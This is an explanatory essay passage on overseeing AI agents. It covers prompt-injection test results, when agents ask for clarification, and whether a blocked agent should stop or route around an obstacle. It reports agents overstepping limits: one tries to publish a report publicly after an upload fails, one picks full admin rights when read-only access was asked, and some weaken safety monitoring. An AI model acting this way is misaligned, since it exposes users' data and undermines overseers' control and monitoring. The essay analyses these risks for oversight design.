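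Another test concerned *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts in July 2026 using 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approvals switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a second reviewer helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 per cent with its automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

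### Asking for missing information

An agent that requests approval has already chosen an action. An agent may also need to ask because it lacks a fact, such as which of two suppliers called Miller the clerk means. A classifier that detects dangerous actions may miss this need, since writing a letter to the wrong Miller looks harmless.

*Claude Code Auto Mode*, citing Anthropic's study, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, at least on complex tasks. This figure doesn't show whether the agent asks at the right time, since an agent that asked about everything would have an even higher one.

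To measure whether an agent asks at the right time, a tester can take 100 tasks, remove a necessary fact from half of them and count the questions in both halves. An agent that scores well on this test can still ask too many unnecessary questions in ordinary use if fewer tasks are incomplete there. Suppose an agent asks in 80 per cent of the incomplete tasks and 20 per cent of the complete ones. In the test, 40 of its 50 questions are necessary. If only one task in ten is incomplete in ordinary use, 100 tasks produce eight necessary questions and 18 unnecessary ones, so fewer than a third are necessary and the user has a reason to stop reading them.

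Such a test should also remove some facts after the task has started. An agent that checks its instructions carefully at the beginning may carry on without asking when a colleague renames a folder halfway through and two folders then fit the description.

### Should a blocked agent stop or find another way?

An agent that meets an obstacle can give up, ask a person, or look for another route. One of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it set out to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. Another agent, asked to arrange read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full administrative control, which would also have advanced its task.

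On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported that month. Gibson (2026) describes its other requirements in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Models must stay strictly within the bounds that operators set and may not widen their own goals. They must accept correction and shutdown by authorised people, and any agent they pass work to must have limits at least as strict. Users and operators cannot override certain bans, such as the one on assisting cyberattacks.

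Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called Microsoft's draft code of conduct a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The code follows from Microsoft AI's earlier argument, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, for advanced AI that stays within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and plans to use the revised code to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well models trained on it behave.

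One argument for giving agents wider discretion is that stopping to ask slows the work. Anthropic concluded in a February study that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, and urged policymakers to avoid rigid controls and instead make sure that people can intervene. Strict rules can also lead users to turn off the checks. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, as some truck drivers switch off an over-cautious brake assistant. Anthropic sells AI systems and reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pieces of code, so it has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions.

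A small calculation shows where each policy fits. Suppose an agent working overnight meets an obstacle, and a way around it saves the plant $200 if it is harmless. If one such detour in 20 does damage, letting the agent take them pays as long as the damage costs less than

0.95 × 200 ÷ 0.05 = $3,800.

Reviewing the agent's work the next morning reduces the damage if someone can still undo what the agent did. The clerk can restore a deleted invoice from a working backup, but she cannot recall a report from people who have already copied it. Letting the agent decide and reviewing its work later therefore suits reversible work, while Microsoft's rule suits publication, payments and changes to the agent's own permissions. Anthropic's practice is close to this. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets outside, and Anthropic still recommends that people check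 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Later review also requires a complete log of the agent's actions. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. A company that relies on later review should therefore prevent the agent from accessing the log or the software that writes it.
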